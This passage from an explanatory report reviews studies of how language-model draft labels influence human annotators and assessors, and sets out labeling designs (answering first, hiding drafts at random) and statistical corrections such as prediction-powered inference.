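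Jain and colleagues also combined the AI's verdicts, when it was confident, with people's majority votes for the 280 hard sentences. Accuracy on the full set was 89.3% with votes from people who had no help and 91.3% with votes from people who saw quotations. But the people who saw quotations voted later, and many could have practiced in earlier rounds. When both sets of votes came from the later round, the figures were 90.3% and 90.5%. Most of the two-point advantage may therefore have come from practice.

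### Edited grades at TREC

TREC is a long-running evaluation of search systems organized by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. In 2024, its trained assessors judged some material from scratch and some with a language model's grades on the screen.

*Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) describes a task in which assessors decided whether a cited passage fully, partly or not at all supported a sentence in a machine-written answer. They worked from scratch on 22 topics. On 14 others, they saw a grade from GPT-4o and could change it. Their grades matched GPT-4o's 56% of the time when they worked from scratch and 72% of the time when they saw its grade.

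The published counts also show how often assessors agreed with each of GPT-4o's grades.

| GPT-4o's grade | Agreement from scratch | Agreement with the grade shown |
|---|---|---|
| Full support | 66% | 76% |
| Partial support | 33% | 59% |
| No support | 76% | 84% |

Agreement rose most for the middle grade, which is only one step away from either alternative. The most serious disagreements did not become less common. Assessors answered "no support" for about 13% of the items that GPT-4o had graded "full support", whether or not they could see its grade. We would expect this pattern if people still reject obvious errors but accept near misses. Some of the difference may also come from the topics, which differed between the two conditions.

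Higher agreement with GPT-4o did not necessarily mean worse labels. Another person judged 537 of the disputed items from scratch. On items the assessors had labeled from scratch, this person agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the assessor 31% of the time. On items where the assessors had seen GPT-4o's grade, the rates were 52% and 37%. Thakur and colleagues found that assessors had sometimes overlooked a statement in the middle of a passage or relied on their own knowledge of the topic.

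But this check covered only disagreements, so it could reveal right grades that assessors had changed but not wrong grades they had approved.

Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues (2024), in *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, studied another TREC task, in which assessors graded a passage's relevance to a search query from 0 to 3. For 27 topics, the assessors worked entirely by hand. For 29 others, a program using GPT-4o removed passages it labeled irrelevant, and assessors graded the rest without seeing its grades. For 30 more, the program removed passages in the same way, but assessors saw its grades for the rest. Comparing the last two methods shows the effect of seeing the grades, although the topics also differed.

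The researchers used the grades to rank 77 sets of search results from 19 teams. They compared these rankings with rankings based on the program's grades alone, using a measure that is 1 when two rankings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated. For individual topics, the average agreement was 0.55 when assessors worked by hand, 0.62 when the program only removed passages and 0.72 when assessors also saw its grades. Across all topics in each group, agreement was between 0.87 and 0.89 for all three methods. Seeing the grades seems to have moved assessors toward the program on individual topics, but the overall rankings were already so similar that this made little difference to them.

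Upadhyay and colleagues conclude that having people edit the program's grades brought no obvious benefit over using the grades unedited. That conclusion applies to ranking search systems, where errors can cancel out across topics, and doesn't show that the individual grades were equally good. Of the passages the program gave its top grade, assessors working by hand gave 263 the same grade and 384 the next grade down. No second assessor graded the same topics, so it is unclear how much of this difference is ordinary disagreement between people.

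### Marked errors in translations

Judging a translation leaves more room for taste, because competent translators can disagree about how serious an error is. In *MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025), professional translators marked errors and their severity, which together determine a translation's score. They marked translations from scratch, and also edited existing marks without knowing whether a person or an automatic system had made them.

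Riley and colleagues tested whether translators would accept false error marks. They added the false marks to another person's real ones, placing them on words that three earlier annotators had left unmarked. On average, translators left 13% of the false marks unchanged in Chinese-to-English translations and 25% in English-to-German translations. A few translators raised these averages, including one who kept 79%.

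Starting from automatic error marks generally improved the translators' results, judged against marks that people had made and then rechecked. It saved 12% of the time for Chinese to English but only 2% for English to German. The automatic systems had found far fewer errors than people did, so the translators still had to add many marks.

Highlighting possible errors can also influence annotators' scores, even when they see no suggested score. In the experiment by Zouhar and colleagues discussed earlier, a program based on GPT-4 highlighted possible errors, and annotators then scored each translation out of 100. The average score was 76.7 with highlights and 81.8 without. Both the program and the annotators who saw its highlights ranked a GPT-4 translation system first, which Zouhar and colleagues regard as a sign of bias toward systems built on the same model.

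### Little direct evidence about preferences

None of these experiments asked people which of two chatbot answers they preferred. A direct test would show a language model's choice to some people and hide it from others who judge the same pairs. Public evidence of this kind is scarce. Companies keep much of their preference collection private, and the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that outsiders have few ways to check how instructions to annotators affect the finished models.

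Machine help can take forms other than a draft label. For *RMB* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, student annotators saw a list of features that Claude 3 Opus had identified as important for answering each prompt. They picked the five that mattered most before choosing the better answer. They agreed with each other on 70% of comparisons for helpfulness and 86% for harmlessness, but these figures alone don't show whether the list influenced them. The guidelines for human annotators of *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a collection of preference data, mention the use of language models. Annotators may consult a model even when the interface shows no draft, so an "unassisted" label is not always free of a model's influence.

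The closest experimental evidence comes from Wu, who had 50 people compare pairs of AI answers, pick the better one and explain why. Four times per person, the explanation page presented the rejected answer as their choice. People failed to notice 91% of these swaps, and some praised the answer they had just rejected. This suggests that such preferences can be weakly held, which would make near-ties easy to influence. But the page presented the choice as the person's own and no longer showed the other answer. People might be more skeptical of a choice they knew came from a machine.

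Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that annotators often have no settled preference and form one on the spot from cues in the task. In their data, removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority's judgment of harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. A machine's suggested winner could be another such cue for an annotator with no settled preference.

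Researchers testing a model as a judge can avoid this influence by hiding its verdicts from the people who check it. In *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026), two people evaluated 60 test cases without seeing any automated verdict. They agreed with the model on 80% and 73% of cases, but their chance-corrected agreement was 0.44 and 0.15. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced 64% and 69% agreement.

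Hiding a model's verdicts from human raters can also reveal the model's biases. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), three people scored work that participants had produced with help from GPT or Claude models. The raters did not see the AI judge's scores, which averaged 0.33 points higher than theirs for GPT-assisted work and 0.16 points higher for Claude-assisted work.

### Answers that are too hard to check alone

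The main case for assistance is that people may be unable to check a difficult answer on their own. If they miss a subtle mistake in a fluent answer, a reward model trained on their choices learns to favor fluency over accuracy. In the DeepMind experiment, crowdworkers without help misjudged about a quarter of the sentences, so labels made from scratch can be poor even when no model has influenced them. Researchers who led this work have since left Google DeepMind to found Sampura Research, a nonprofit that plans to start by combining people and AI to build better judges.

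One argument against showing people a model's verdict is that those who need help judging an answer are also less able to tell when the help is wrong. If they simply follow the verdict, their labels add little to the model's own. A further objection applies to preferences because, as Jain and colleagues point out, people are by definition more accurate than AI about what people prefer. A model can give people facts that change their preference, but if they follow its verdict on a near-tie, they replace their own preference with the model's.

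Many comparisons involve both facts and taste. For example, one answer might cite a study while another gives a shorter explanation. A search result can help the annotator check whether the study exists without suggesting which answer to prefer. If both answers are correct, the annotator can still decide whether the shorter one is better. The DeepMind results make this approach promising, but they come from factual judgments. The translation experiment also suggests that even help without a verdict can affect how people score an answer.

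## Designs that combine assisted and unassisted labels

A project can collect labels that no draft has influenced by asking annotators for their own answer before showing the draft, or by hiding the draft completely on a random share of the items. Asking first gives every item an unassisted label but uses up the time that drafts would save. Random hiding takes much less time. A project can use it to measure how far drafts shift the labels and, with some extra labeling, to correct its totals and averages.

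### Answering before the draft appears

In an answer-first design, the annotator labels the item before seeing the machine's draft. The draft then appears, and the annotator keeps or changes the label. The software saves both the original label and the final one.

The language-learning company Duolingo used a version of this design for *WhoSaidIt*. The company started with about 195,000 short texts with inconsistent labels and selected between 2,400 and 3,000 per label to be labeled again. One trained annotator per language relabeled these texts without seeing the model's answers. A senior expert then audited a random selection, along with some of the texts on which the model and the annotator disagreed. The annotator's label stood unless there was clear evidence against it.

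The paper doesn't test whether this order gave better labels than showing the model's answers from the start, but experiments on other tasks have compared the two. In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026), trainee teachers read about classroom situations and chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. One group answered, saw an AI recommendation, and then gave a final answer. Another group saw the recommendation from the start. Half of the 12 recommendations were wrong.

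| | Answered first | Saw the AI first |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendation: final answer right | 53.5% | 37.3% |
| Wrong recommendation: copied completely | 25.8% | 46.8% |
| Right recommendation: final answer right | 65.2% | 66.2% |

Answering before seeing the recommendation raised accuracy by 16 points when the recommendation was wrong. When it was right, accuracy fell by one point, which could be due to chance. If these estimates are accurate, answering first improves the final answers overall when more than about 6% of recommendations are wrong. But the confidence interval for right recommendations includes a loss of roughly 12 points, which would raise that threshold to 43%. The experiment therefore can't show whether answering first would help with a model that is right 95% of the time.

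People can also give a good first answer and then abandon it. In the first experiment in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), 150 people read witness statements and judged whether the defendants in three criminal cases had a low, medium or high probability of guilt. In the last case, a supposed AI assessment contradicted the statements. Among people who judged this case before seeing the assessment, 66% were right, compared with 37% of those who had already seen it. But after the first group saw the assessment, only 43% gave a right final answer. In the other group, 34% were right when they confirmed or modified the assessment, and the difference between 43% and 34% could be due to chance.

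Only 17% of participants adopted the wrong assessment. Another 45% settled on "medium", by the paper's counts, so the bad advice mostly made people hedge. A second experiment with 260 people and nine cases gave a similar result. The answer-first group gave better first answers but had no detectable advantage once both groups had seen the advice. A project that kept only the final answers would have lost most of the benefit of asking first.

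Experts may have the opposite problem and ignore the draft once they have answered. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, had 19 veterinary radiologists look for 33 possible findings in X-rays of 40 dogs. The eight who answered before seeing the AI's answers later changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers, or about 5% of those that disagreed with the AI. The AI was right more often than the radiologists, so many of the suggestions they ignored would have been improvements.

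Fogliato and colleagues also analyzed separately the findings on which radiologists seldom disagree, where the reference labels are most reliable. When the AI was right about these, people who saw its answers at once were right 96% of the time, compared with 94% for those who answered first. When the AI was wrong, the figures were 62% and 66%. The AI's wrong answers were uncommon, so accuracy across all findings was nearly the same, at 91% and 90%. The experiment was too small to detect such a difference reliably.

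Seeing other evidence first may weaken a model's influence even if people don't record an answer. In *First Impressions* (2026), AI summaries swayed people's ratings more when they came before user reviews than when they came after. The order did not change the reviews' influence. But people may not like designs that slow them down. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested several ways of making people think before accepting an AI's advice. These reduced overreliance more than explanations did, but people trusted and liked the system somewhat less.

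### What answering first costs in time

If the software shows the draft only when it differs from the annotator's answer, the average time per item is

t_D + d × t_R,

where t_D is the time to label from scratch, d is the share of items on which the answer and the draft differ, and t_R is the time to reconsider. With 30 seconds for labeling from scratch, 20% disagreement and 10 seconds to reconsider, an item takes 32 seconds. If checking a draft takes 10 seconds, answering first takes more than three times as long. It can't be faster than labeling from scratch, so its value lies in the second opinion.

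Duolingo eventually saved time through a different method. The researchers had used a language model to help refine the labeling guidelines, then turned those guidelines into prompts. With these prompts, models did in about three hours a job that had taken annotators two weeks.

Measured times are less clear than the formula. In the X-ray experiment, the median time per image was 139 seconds for people who answered before seeing the AI's answers and 152 for people who saw them immediately, and the averages were almost identical. But individual radiologists averaged from one minute to more than six, so a comparison of 19 people could easily miss a real difference. Those who saw the AI's answers immediately may also have spent more time considering them.

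Singh, Gunda and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, combined experiments on finding small growths in lung scans. Consulting AI after a first reading added 78 seconds per scan compared with reading without it, while seeing its marks from the start saved 11 seconds. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the interval for the saving extends about eight minutes in both directions. *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging*, a guide from the European Society of Thoracic Imaging, cites several direct comparisons in which readers who saw the marks from the start were faster but performed slightly worse.

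### Hiding drafts at random

With random hiding, the model drafts a label for every item and the software stores it. Before an annotator opens an item, the software decides at random whether to show the draft, hiding perhaps one in ten. The annotator checks the drafts that appear and labels the other items from scratch. The project can then compare how often final labels match the stored drafts with and without a visible draft. Schroeder and colleagues made this comparison by giving separate groups of crowdworkers the same quotations with and without suggestions, but random hiding allows it during ordinary labeling. Beck and colleagues could have used random hiding to find out whether their participants would have made the same mistakes without a draft.

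The project has to choose at random which drafts to hide, so that the two groups of items differ only in whether the draft is visible. Suppose that people working from scratch match the model's label on 95% of easy items and 60% of hard ones, that a fifth of the items are hard, and that seeing a draft has no effect. If the project hides drafts on the hard items and shows them on the easy ones, labels will match the draft 95% of the time when it is visible and 60% when it is hidden. The project would wrongly attribute the 35-point difference to the drafts. With random hiding, both figures would be 88%.

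The same problem arises if annotators can reveal a hidden draft or skip an item. They will probably do so most often on hard items, which leaves easier items in the group labeled without drafts. The software should therefore offer neither option.

Hiding drafts only on hard items would also leave the model's confident mistakes unexamined. Projects usually use the model's uncertainty to decide which items are hard, but a model can label an American Staffordshire terrier as a Staffordshire bull terrier with high confidence. *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026) describes a process that covers both uncertain and confident labels. Experts review the items on which a model has low confidence, plus a random sample of items to check the model's work.

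A project can still hide more drafts on hard items if it also hides some on easy ones and records the probabilities. It might hide 40% of the drafts on hard items and 5% on easy ones, measure the effect separately for each kind, and weight the results by how common each kind is. *WhoSaidIt* selected about two texts where the model and the old labels disagreed for every one where they agreed. This finds mistakes efficiently, but the paper warns that the result is not an unbiased sample of Duolingo's texts.

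### Separating useful agreement from harm

The comparison gives a direct estimate of acceptance inflation:

P(label = draft | shown) − P(label = draft | hidden).

This figure alone doesn't show whether drafts are doing harm. If a share w of the drafts is wrong, acceptance inflation is

(1 − w) × I_right + w × I_wrong,

where I_right and I_wrong are the increases in agreement with right and wrong drafts. An increase on right drafts means that people made fewer mistakes. An increase on wrong drafts is harm, except where the annotator would have given a different wrong answer anyway.

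In the table below, two invented projects both have an acceptance inflation of five points, and a tenth of the drafts are wrong.

| Labels that match the draft | Right drafts | Wrong drafts | All drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either project, draft hidden | 88% | 8% | 80% |
| Project A, draft shown | 93.6% | 8% | 85% |
| Project B, draft shown | 88% | 58% | 85% |

Drafts make Project A's labels five points more accurate. In Project B, they don't correct any human mistakes, and half of the model's errors that people would otherwise have avoided or replaced end up in the dataset. To find out which project its own resembles, a team needs reference labels for a random sample of both the items labeled with drafts shown and those labeled with drafts hidden. These reference labels need to come from people who haven't seen the drafts.

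*Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023) reports a laboratory experiment from which the harmful part can be calculated. Students classified images of invented tissue as healthy or diseased, based on whether they contained more dark or light cells. A fictitious AI gave the wrong answer for ten images with nearly equal numbers of each. Students who saw its advice misclassified 2.2 of these ten on average, and students without it misclassified 0.7. There were only two possible answers, so every misclassification matched the AI's answer. Acceptance inflation on wrong advice was therefore 15 percentage points, even though students could usually answer correctly on their own.

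### When a model's influence carries over

An annotator who has checked hundreds of drafts may pick up the model's labeling patterns and repeat them on items that have no draft. In a second experiment, Vicente and Matute had a new group of people classify 60 images with the AI's advice and then 25 without it. They kept making the AI's mistakes after the advice stopped. A follow-up, *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, reports that warnings can reduce this effect.

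Answer-first designs have the same weakness. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) had people judge whether groups of faces looked more sad or more happy. Participants answered, saw an AI's answer and could then change their own. Half of the groups were more sad, but the AI chose "more sad" about 65% of the time. Before participants had seen any of the AI's answers, they chose "more sad" for 49.9% of the groups. By the last block of trials, 61.4% of their first answers were "more sad", about three-quarters of the way to the AI's rate.

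In *Analysis of Automatic Annotation Suggestions for Hard Discourse-Level Tasks in Expert Domains*, Schulz, Meyer and colleagues (2019) looked for carry-over in real labeling work. Experts marked steps of reasoning, such as proposing a diagnosis or weighing evidence, in texts by students of medicine and teaching. Some experts received a model's suggestions in certain rounds, and two in each subject never did. The table shows how much higher chance-corrected agreement with the main model was among the assisted experts than among the others.

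| Stage of the work | Medicine | Teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Before any suggestions | −0.02 | +0.03 |
| Three rounds with the main model's suggestions | +0.07 to +0.14 | +0.08 to +0.14 |
| First later round without suggestions | +0.07 | +0.02 |
| Second later round without suggestions | +0.04 | 0.00 |

In medicine, part of the extra agreement remained after the suggestions stopped, while in teaching it nearly disappeared. Schulz and colleagues consider the bias negligible, partly because assisted experts agreed with unassisted experts about as well as the unassisted experts agreed among themselves. With only five experts in medicine and four in teaching, one person's habits could account for much of the difference between the two fields.

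Carry-over makes acceptance inflation look smaller than it is. Suppose people who have never seen the model's drafts would match 80% of them, and people who see a draft match 85%. If experience with the model raises agreement to 83% even when the draft is hidden, the project will measure an effect of two points instead of five. The project can test for carry-over by giving a random sample of items to a few people who never see drafts. If their answers match the drafts less often than the regular annotators' answers do when drafts are hidden, the regular annotators have probably started to label more like the model.

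### How many drafts to hide

To compare two agreement rates, p₁ and p₂, with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

items. For rates of 85% and 80%, this is about 900 items with the draft shown and 900 with it hidden.

The formula assumes that every answer is independent of the others, but some people agree with drafts more readily than others do. If each person labels m items and answers from the same person have a correlation of ρ, the required number is larger by a factor of

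1 + (m − 1) × ρ.

With 50 items per person and a correlation of only 0.02, this factor is 1.98, so each group needs almost 1,800 items, or 36 people. These numbers apply when different people work in the two groups. If everyone labels both kinds of item, a person's general tendency to agree affects both rates and largely cancels out of the difference, so fewer items may be enough.

A project can also hide fewer drafts by making the shown group larger than the hidden one. If it hides one draft in ten, the shown group is nine times as large, and the estimate of its rate is much more precise. Without the adjustment for correlation, a project of about 5,500 items needs to hide only about 550 of them to detect the same five-point difference.

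Measuring the harm from wrong drafts separately takes more work because they are scarce. To detect a rise from 10% to 25% in agreement with wrong drafts, a project needs about 100 of them in each group. If a tenth of all drafts are wrong, it needs reference labels for about 1,000 items per group to find that many.

If a project hides a share h of its drafts, the average time per item is

(1 − h) × t_A + h × t_D,

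where t_A is the time with a draft and t_D the time from scratch. At 10 seconds with a draft and 30 without, hiding 10% raises the average from 10 seconds to 12, so the project still saves 60% of the time instead of 67%. Hiding 550 drafts would add about three hours of work in total. With the slower times measured for *AnnoABSA*, hiding 10% would raise the average from 24.2 seconds to 25.3 and reduce the saving from 30% to 27%.

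The two designs can also be combined. After an annotator labels an item without seeing the draft, the software can save that label and then show the draft. The project gets unassisted labels for a random tenth of its items, and the annotator can still fix an oversight. But each draft shown this way also gives the annotator another chance to learn how the model tends to label.

### Correcting an average

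Researchers often want a single figure from a dataset, such as the share of comments that express mistrust of doctors. If drafts have shifted the labels, this figure may be wrong, but a small number of unassisted labels can correct it. Researchers draw a random sample of items and have each one labeled by one person who sees the draft and another who doesn't. They have to be different people because someone who labels the same item twice may remember the first answer.

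If A_i is the assisted label of item i, U_i its unassisted label, N the number of items in the dataset and n the number in the sample, the corrected average is

(1/N) × Σ A_i + (1/n) × Σ (U_i − A_i).

The first sum covers the whole dataset, and the second covers only the sample. For a yes-or-no label, "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0.

Suppose a project has 10,000 comments, and the assisted labels mark 30% of them as mistrustful. The project draws 400 comments at random and has them labeled both with and without assistance.

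| | Unassisted "yes" | Unassisted "no" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assisted "yes" | 88 | 36 | 124 |
| Assisted "no" | 12 | 264 | 276 |
| Total | 100 | 300 | 400 |

In the sample, 25% of the unassisted labels and 31% of the assisted ones are "yes", a difference of −6 percentage points. The corrected share is therefore 30 − 6 = 24%. This is lower than the 25% from the unassisted labels alone because the formula adjusts for the sample containing slightly more mistrustful comments than the whole dataset, as the assisted "yes" shares indicate (31% versus 30%).

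The corrected figure has a margin of error of about 3.3 points, compared with 4.2 for the 400 unassisted labels alone. Reaching 3.3 points with only unassisted labels would take about 640 of them. The assisted labels help because they usually match the unassisted ones, so the differences between the two vary less from item to item than the labels do.

If the assisted labels were nearly unrelated to the unassisted ones, this correction would make the estimate less precise. Multiplying every assisted label in the formula by a weight λ between 0 and 1 can prevent this. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed λ, and that a suitable λ makes it at least as precise as using only the labels from people. In this example the best weight is about 0.67, which gives an estimate of 24.3% with a margin of 3.0 points.

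Checking all 10,000 drafts is still a poor use of time if the project needs only the average. At 10 seconds each, the checks take about 28 hours. In that time people could label another 3,300 comments from scratch, which would reduce the margin of error to about 1.4 points. The correction makes sense when the project needs a label for every item anyway, for instance to train a model, and also needs a reliable total.

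### Prediction-powered inference and its successors

The same estimator is the basis of prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. That method normally uses a model's predictions where this design uses labels that people have checked. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) describes the two parts of the formula as a prediction average and a bias correction. It also states that the labeled and unlabeled items must come from the same population and that the model must not have learned from the data used for the estimate. If the drafting model had trained on the 400 unassisted labels, its drafts would be unusually good for those comments, and the correction would be too small.

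Survey statisticians had used differences in this way long before. *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (2026) cites work by Cassel, Särndal and Wretman on what they called difference estimation.

Design-based supervised learning, which Egami and colleagues also introduced in 2023, handles samples in which some items had a higher chance of selection than others. As *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) explains, it serves researchers who use automated text labels as variables in a regression, where systematic labeling errors can distort the estimated relationships. If π_i is the known probability of choosing item i for an unassisted label, each item in the sample gets the adjusted value

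A_i + (U_i − A_i) / π_i,

and every other item keeps its assisted label. An item with a 5% chance of selection stands for 20 similar ones, so its difference counts 20 times. One with a 40% chance counts 2.5 times. This makes it safe to sample hard items more heavily, as long as every item has some chance of selection.

Several later methods choose more carefully which items people label unassisted. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) describes methods that send people the items on which the model is least certain, then reweight the results as above. Teams are often tempted to check the results after every batch and stop when they seem clear enough, but then they can't rely on an ordinary confidence interval. The paper's method is designed to stay valid however the team decides when to stop.

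*Beyond Hard Labels* finds that a draft that records the model's probabilities, such as 55% "yes" and 45% "no", can make the corrected estimate more precise than one that records only "yes". *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) derives formulas for the number of labels a project needs. These reduce to the classical formulas when the predictions contain no useful information, so a project that expects poor drafts should plan for as many labels as it would need without them.

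### Limits of the correction

The correction applies to averages, not to individual labels. In the example where 400 of 10,000 comments were sampled, each comment had a 4% chance of selection, so one with an assisted "yes" and an unassisted "no" gets an adjusted value of 1 − 25 = −24, which is meaningless as a yes-or-no answer. The adjusted values give the right total, but they don't show a developer which of the other 9,600 labels are wrong. Estimating the average for a subgroup, such as comments by older people, also requires enough sampled comments from that subgroup.

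The method also treats the unassisted labels as correct. A model's accuracy is an average too, so a project can use the method to correct the score of the model that drafted its labels. In the example from the section on flattered models, the drafting model scored 95.1% against approved labels. Correcting that score with a random sample of unassisted labels would lower it to about 82.8%, although the model was right 90% of the time. The corrected score no longer favors the drafting model over its rivals, but it is lowered by the mistakes of the people who labeled from scratch.

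The correction can make an estimate less accurate if drafts help people notice things they would otherwise miss. Routine annotators for *WhoSaidIt* often found only about half of the texts that deserved a label. Suppose 10% of texts imply that the speaker is vegetarian, people working from scratch mark 5%, and people who see drafts mark 8%. The correction would move the estimate from 8% to 5%, further from the true 10%.

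For questions with no single standard, *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) estimates a separate average for each demographic group of annotators. It collects more labels from the groups whose answers the model predicts badly, and reweights the labels so that each group's average stays unbiased.

When a question has a right answer, a project can improve the standard by having two people label each sampled item independently and an adjudicator settle their differences, as the health statisticians did. If there are too many classes for anyone to label from scratch, labelers could choose from a short list of candidates instead. Any candidates from the drafting model should be unmarked and in random order, or the list will again steer labelers toward the draft.
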